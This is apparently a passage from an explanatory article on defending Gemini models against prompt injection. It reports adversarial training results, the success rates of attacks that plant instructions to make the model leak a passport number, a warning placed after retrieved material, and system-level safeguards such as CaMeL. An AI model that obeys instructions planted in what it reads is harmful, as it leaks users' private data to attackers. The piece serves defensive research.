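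Google's main improvement came from adversarial training. The team generated thousands of successful attacks on simulated conversations, paired them with responses that carried out the user's request and ignored the attack, and trained Gemini 2.5 on the results. They saw no noticeable loss of general ability.

The training made Gemini 2.5 a good deal more robust than Gemini 2.0, but by much less than the old attacks suggested. Those attacks, made for Gemini 2.0, succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The team then ran three automatic attacks directly against Gemini 2.5, each trying to extract a passport number in two scenarios. Success rates ranged from 0% to 94.6% and averaged about 42%, down from 89% for Gemini 2.0.

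Shi and colleagues placed a simple warning after the retrieved material, telling the model not to reveal private information. On Gemini 2.0, the warning limited the strongest attack's success rate to 10.8%. On Gemini 2.5, the warning and the adversarial training together reduced that rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. But the warning can stop a model from sharing information when the user wants it to. The researchers also suspect that it suits their simple scenario, in which the attacker needs only one extra action. Even 6.2% is a lot for an attack that one person can email to thousands of users, although deployed versions of Gemini have further protections that were not included in these tests.

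The models in all these experiments are older or much smaller than the best ones now available, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current products. Shi and colleagues' broader conclusion depends less on the model. They regard training as necessary but never sufficient, because nobody can list every possible attack, and they want protection at every layer of the system. One approach, CaMeL, treats the model as untrusted and builds safeguards around it. Companies handle fraud against their staff similarly, by training employees to think twice and limiting how much money each can send.

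It is still unclear how reasoning compares with such safeguards. He and colleagues left CaMeL out of their tests because current benchmarks don't allow a fair comparison. In some tasks, a system that plans every step in advance never has to read the planted instruction as a possible command. In others, it can't finish because the right next step depends on the content of the untrusted material.
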